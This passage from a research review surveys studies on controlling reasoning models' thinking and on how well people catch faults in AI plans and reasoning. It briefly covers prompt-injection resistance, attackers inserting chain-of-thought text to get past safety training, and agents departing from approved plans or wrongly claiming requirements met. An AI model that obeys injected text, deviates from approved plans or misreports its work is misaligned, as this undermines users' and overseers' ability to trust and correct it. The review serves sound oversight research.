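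The six open models followed instructions about their reasoning 15.6% of the time on average, compared with 57.3% for instructions about their answers. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate for answers, at 78.7%, but its rate for reasoning was only 25.0%. No model reasoned in JSON or in capitals. The models followed instructions about which language to reason in much more often, and DeepSeek-R1 did so every time. Results for word limits should be compared with a baseline of about 20%, because the researchers set each limit so that a model would meet it that often without being told to.

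Training GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning that follows such instructions raised its compliance from 11% to 27%. All of these models date from 2025. The instructions also concern the form of the reasoning, and breaking them needn't affect the answer. A model that can't reason in capitals might still consider a particular objection when told to, but ReasonIF doesn't measure compliance with that kind of instruction.

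### Putting the instruction into the thinking

Someone who runs an open model can also write part of its thinking. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a method that inserts a sentence into the thinking, written in the first person as if by the model. If the user asks for an itinerary without commas, the thinking begins with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" and the model continues from there. On a benchmark of such instructions, this raised compliance by 3.0 to 6.7 points across four models. The instructions applied to the answers, so the result doesn't contradict ReasonIF.

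The researchers also tested whether models would ignore stray instructions inside material they were meant to process. They put a rule about this in the prompt, in the thinking or in both. The table shows the percentage of stray instructions that each model ignored.

| Model | No rule | Rule in prompt | Rule in thinking | Rule in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 57.6 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 62.6 |
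| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 34.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 34.8 | 46.2 | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.2 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 43.4 |

Putting the rule in both the prompt and the thinking worked best for every model. The researchers attribute the benefit to attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each new token draws on earlier ones. In the examples they inspected, the thinking drew mostly on itself and little on the prompt. That can't be the whole explanation, since for QwQ the rule worked better in the prompt than in the thinking.

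Position within the thinking also matters. In tests of whether a model would refuse harmful requests, a sentence at the start of the thinking worked better than one in the middle or near the end. The researchers suggest that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it runs. Xiong and colleagues similarly found that when a model followed an inserted false step, the step was more likely to change the conclusion as expected if it came early. But open corrections were more effective late in the draft, perhaps because the model had more earlier reasoning to return to.

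A longer inserted text isn't always better. More detailed safety instructions led the model to refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones.

Most companies that sell access to closed models don't let users write in the model's chain of thought, and some also check that nobody has altered it. When Han and colleagues pasted flawed reasoning into an ordinary conversation instead, models often treated it as something the user had said. Letting users write in the chain of thought would give them more control, but it could also let attackers insert text that gets around a model's safety training.

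## How well people check and correct plans and reasoning

Editing a plan or a chain of thought only helps users who can tell what is wrong with it. Researchers have tested this by showing people plans and reasoning that are sometimes faulty and counting how many faults the participants find or fix. These experiments measure how well people read an intermediate structure, not whether the model's output depends on it. A user could correct every mistake in a plan and still get a bad result, because agents often depart from plans that people have approved.

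### Editing an assistant's plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, had 248 people use an assistant based on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a numbered plan with substeps, then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. The researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with correct ones. They divided the participants into four groups of about 60:

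- One group had no say, and the assistant planned and acted alone.
- One group had a say in execution, and could approve each action, give feedback or choose a different action.
- One group had a say in planning, and could add, delete, reword or split steps before the assistant acted.
- One group had a say in both.

The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered the whole task in full detail, and checked whether the final result was correct. They also asked people whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome. Trust in a plan counted as well placed if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating.

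| Say in | Plan quality (1–5) | Correct results (%) | Well-placed trust in plan (%) | Well-placed trust in execution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.8 | 54 | 51 | 66 |
| Execution | 3.8 | 53 | 50 | 65 |
| Planning | 3.6 | 47 | 50 | 64 |
| Both | 3.7 | 56 | 50 | 65 |

The last column leaves out cases in which someone's edits had made the plan worse. A say in planning significantly lowered the average quality of the plans, but the groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. These averages hide large differences between tasks, as the percentages of correct results show:

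| Task | Flaw in the original plan | Neither | Execution | Planning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | two transactions in one step | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Paying a credit card | missing step | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Booking a TV repair | unnecessary step | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Setting alarms | none | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Booking flights | none | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Planning a trip to Japan | none | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |

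The currency plan included everything the user had asked for, but it put buying euros and selling dollars under the same main step. The assistant could take only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step fixed the problem, but few people did so successfully. Although the tutorial had explained the one-action rule, someone who checked only the plan's content would have found nothing missing. People who could intervene only during execution couldn't fix the problem, because they couldn't go back and add a step.

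In the alarm task, people made a correct plan worse. When they were involved only in planning, the plan's average rating fell from 5.0 to 4.3 and the success rate fell by 20 points. Deletions are a likely cause. Across all six tasks, people deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split them 126 times. Deleting a step also deleted its substeps, which held details the assistant needed, such as times and dates. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed, and others may have cut details for the same reason.

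For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who approved each action could catch this and succeeded much more often, though more than three-quarters of their trips still went wrong. Across all tasks, about a third of the top-rated plans led to a wrong result. He et al. conclude that involving people in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning.

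### Trust in plausible plans

Half of the original plans were flawed, so trusting every plan would have been right 50% of the time, and each group's trust was well placed about that often. People in the group with no say trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. He and colleagues had expected editing to make people more critical, but it didn't. They suggest the plans misled people by looking plausible, since they were neatly organised and covered most of each request.

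Their measure of trust in plans is weak because a flawed plan can still work. The credit card plan lacked a step for looking up the full card number, yet the assistant working alone got the right result 78% of the time. People who trusted that plan were usually right about the outcome, but their trust counts as misplaced under this measure. Trust in the execution is a better test, and giving people a say in planning or execution did not improve that either.

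Checking also took effort. Having a say in planning affected how people rated mental demand, time pressure and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire, while having a say in execution affected how they rated effort and their own performance. Workload was higher for people with a say in both, and the researchers paid them for forty minutes instead of the planned thirty. People were also less confident about the stages they had a say in, but no better at telling good outcomes from bad ones.

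People who were more inclined to trust automation were slightly worse at judging the results. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites other evidence that people with favourable attitudes to AI rely on it too much.

Professional developers also take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes developers who plan jointly with coding agents, watch them work and review the results, but sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers also treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects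 much more often on some than on others.

### Finding mistakes in worked solutions

A better display can make mistakes easier to find. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 undergraduates solutions to GSM8K problems. One problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, which is 5 × 10 = 50. Each student reviewed ten solutions in one of four formats:

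- Plain text presented the solution as ordinary paragraphs.
- Highlighted steps split the same text into blocks and marked the important numbers in colour.
- Pseudo-code gave each step a line like one in a computer program, next to a list of the current values.
- The graph placed the values in boxes and used lines to show the operations that connected them.

Nine of the ten solutions contained an inserted error, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. Students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the faulty step.

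| Format | Correct judgements (%) | Faulty step found (%) | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

All three new formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. They did not differ significantly from one another in correct judgements, so the graph's lead may be due to chance. No two formats differed significantly in speed.

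A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column, higher than any of the four averages. The second column is more informative, because the faulty step is hard to guess in a solution with four to seven steps. Each student saw only one correct solution, so there is little evidence on whether the new formats also make people reject correct reasoning.

The experiment can't show which feature helped, because the new formats changed more than the form of the solution. They also put the problem next to the solution, summarised the key numbers and used matching colours, and two of them showed one step at a time. The problems were at school level, so undergraduates could probably have solved them without help. People checking harder reasoning often can't solve the problem themselves, and a model's own mistakes may be less obvious than deliberately inserted ones.

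### When the mistake is not in the display

A flowchart was the least effective format in research on a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

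The second study compared three formats for summarizing an agent's finished tasks. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the comparison is only rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process seemed reasonable.

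The two flowcharts showed different information, which may explain the conflicting results. Zhou and colleagues' graph showed every number and operation, so a student could find the mistake by checking the arithmetic against the problem. Magentic-UI's flowchart summarised what the agent had done. It might show a search for ticket prices without showing that the agent had guessed one of them.

In the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the agent's full record and linked each item to its evidence. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% using the record alone, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful difference. They took 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer instead of 271, but when they accepted one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The checklist may have contributed to this false confidence, because the researchers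 had filled it in from the agent's own record, and a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met appeared with a green tick.

### Explanations and second drafts

In a preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. They saw two plans from a conventional planning program, which was always right, and two from each of three versions of GPT-4o, which were right half the time. One version gave only the plan, one added an explanation, and one let people choose where the model should start rewriting it.

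On average, people judged 1.52 of the two plans correctly with GPT-4o alone and 1.76 with explanations, a significant improvement. But the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and stated in them whether the plan was correct, and people read them before judging. The result therefore shows that people usually accept an accurate verdict. It does not show that a model's own explanations would help them.

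With rewriting, people judged only 1.38 of the two plans correctly on average, but they trusted the planner more afterwards than with GPT-4o alone (4.45 against 3.85 on a seven-point scale). Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the model would correct itself and checked the new plan less carefully as a result.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested model-written explanations. They gave high school graduates difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw different material with the answers. The table gives percentages, and the third column is calculated from other figures in the paper.

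| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 53 | 54 |
| Full reasoning | 76 | 55 | 60 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65 | 52 | 56 |
| Argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 58 |
| Arguments for and against | 68 | 47 | 60 |

The reasoning made people accept many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones, so Palod and colleagues' conclusion that it persuaded people without informing them seems too strong. But it did not help people reject wrong answers. Arguments on both sides reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about six percentage points, but the groups were so small that this could be due to chance.

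### Editing reasoning and planning together

Researchers have since had users test tools similar to the Text-Blueprint plan editor. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that displays DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a tree and pauses to ask the user questions. Sixteen people used it to think through personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over their parents' finances. They rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 out of 7, compared with 4.19 when they could edit it only as plain text. Their satisfaction with the final answers did not differ significantly between the two versions.

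Even with the tree, people rarely made edits unless the system asked for their input. One participant said of the plain-text version, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Their additions could affect the answer. For example, after one participant wrote that a friend tended to gaslight people, the model included advice for that situation. The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether editing made the answers more accurate.

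In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) let 16 researchers plan literature searches with an agent. They could edit a step, do it themselves, or correct its result before the agent went on. Unlike the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute*, they could also change the plan after work had begun. They edited about a third of the 86 steps and found the agent easier to steer than an ordinary chatbot (median 4 versus 3 out of 5). They spent 34% of the session inspecting outputs, versus 54% with the chatbot, but did not rate the results as more useful. This study did not measure accuracy either.

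*Deep Interaction* (2026) describes a system, now in trial use, in which users edit a model's chain of thought and the model then writes a new answer. The model receives only the question and the edited reasoning, without the rest of the conversation. This removes some of the text that could lead it back to its old answer, but it can still answer directly from the question without using the edited reasoning.

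### Guessing which steps the model used

People who can follow a chain of thought may still not know which parts of it influenced the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B had written for GSM8K problems. They removed one sentence, kept the others, and checked whether the model wrote a different sentence at a later point. For each of 50 questions, 80 people had to pick which of four sentences changed the later one when removed. They were right 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

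In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started to consider what it should find first. Removing a more obvious choice, the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, made no difference because the model could still get the number from the problem itself.

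The test measures influence on a later sentence, not on the final answer. Removing the remark about going step by step might change the reasoning that follows without changing the answer that James runs 540 metres a week.
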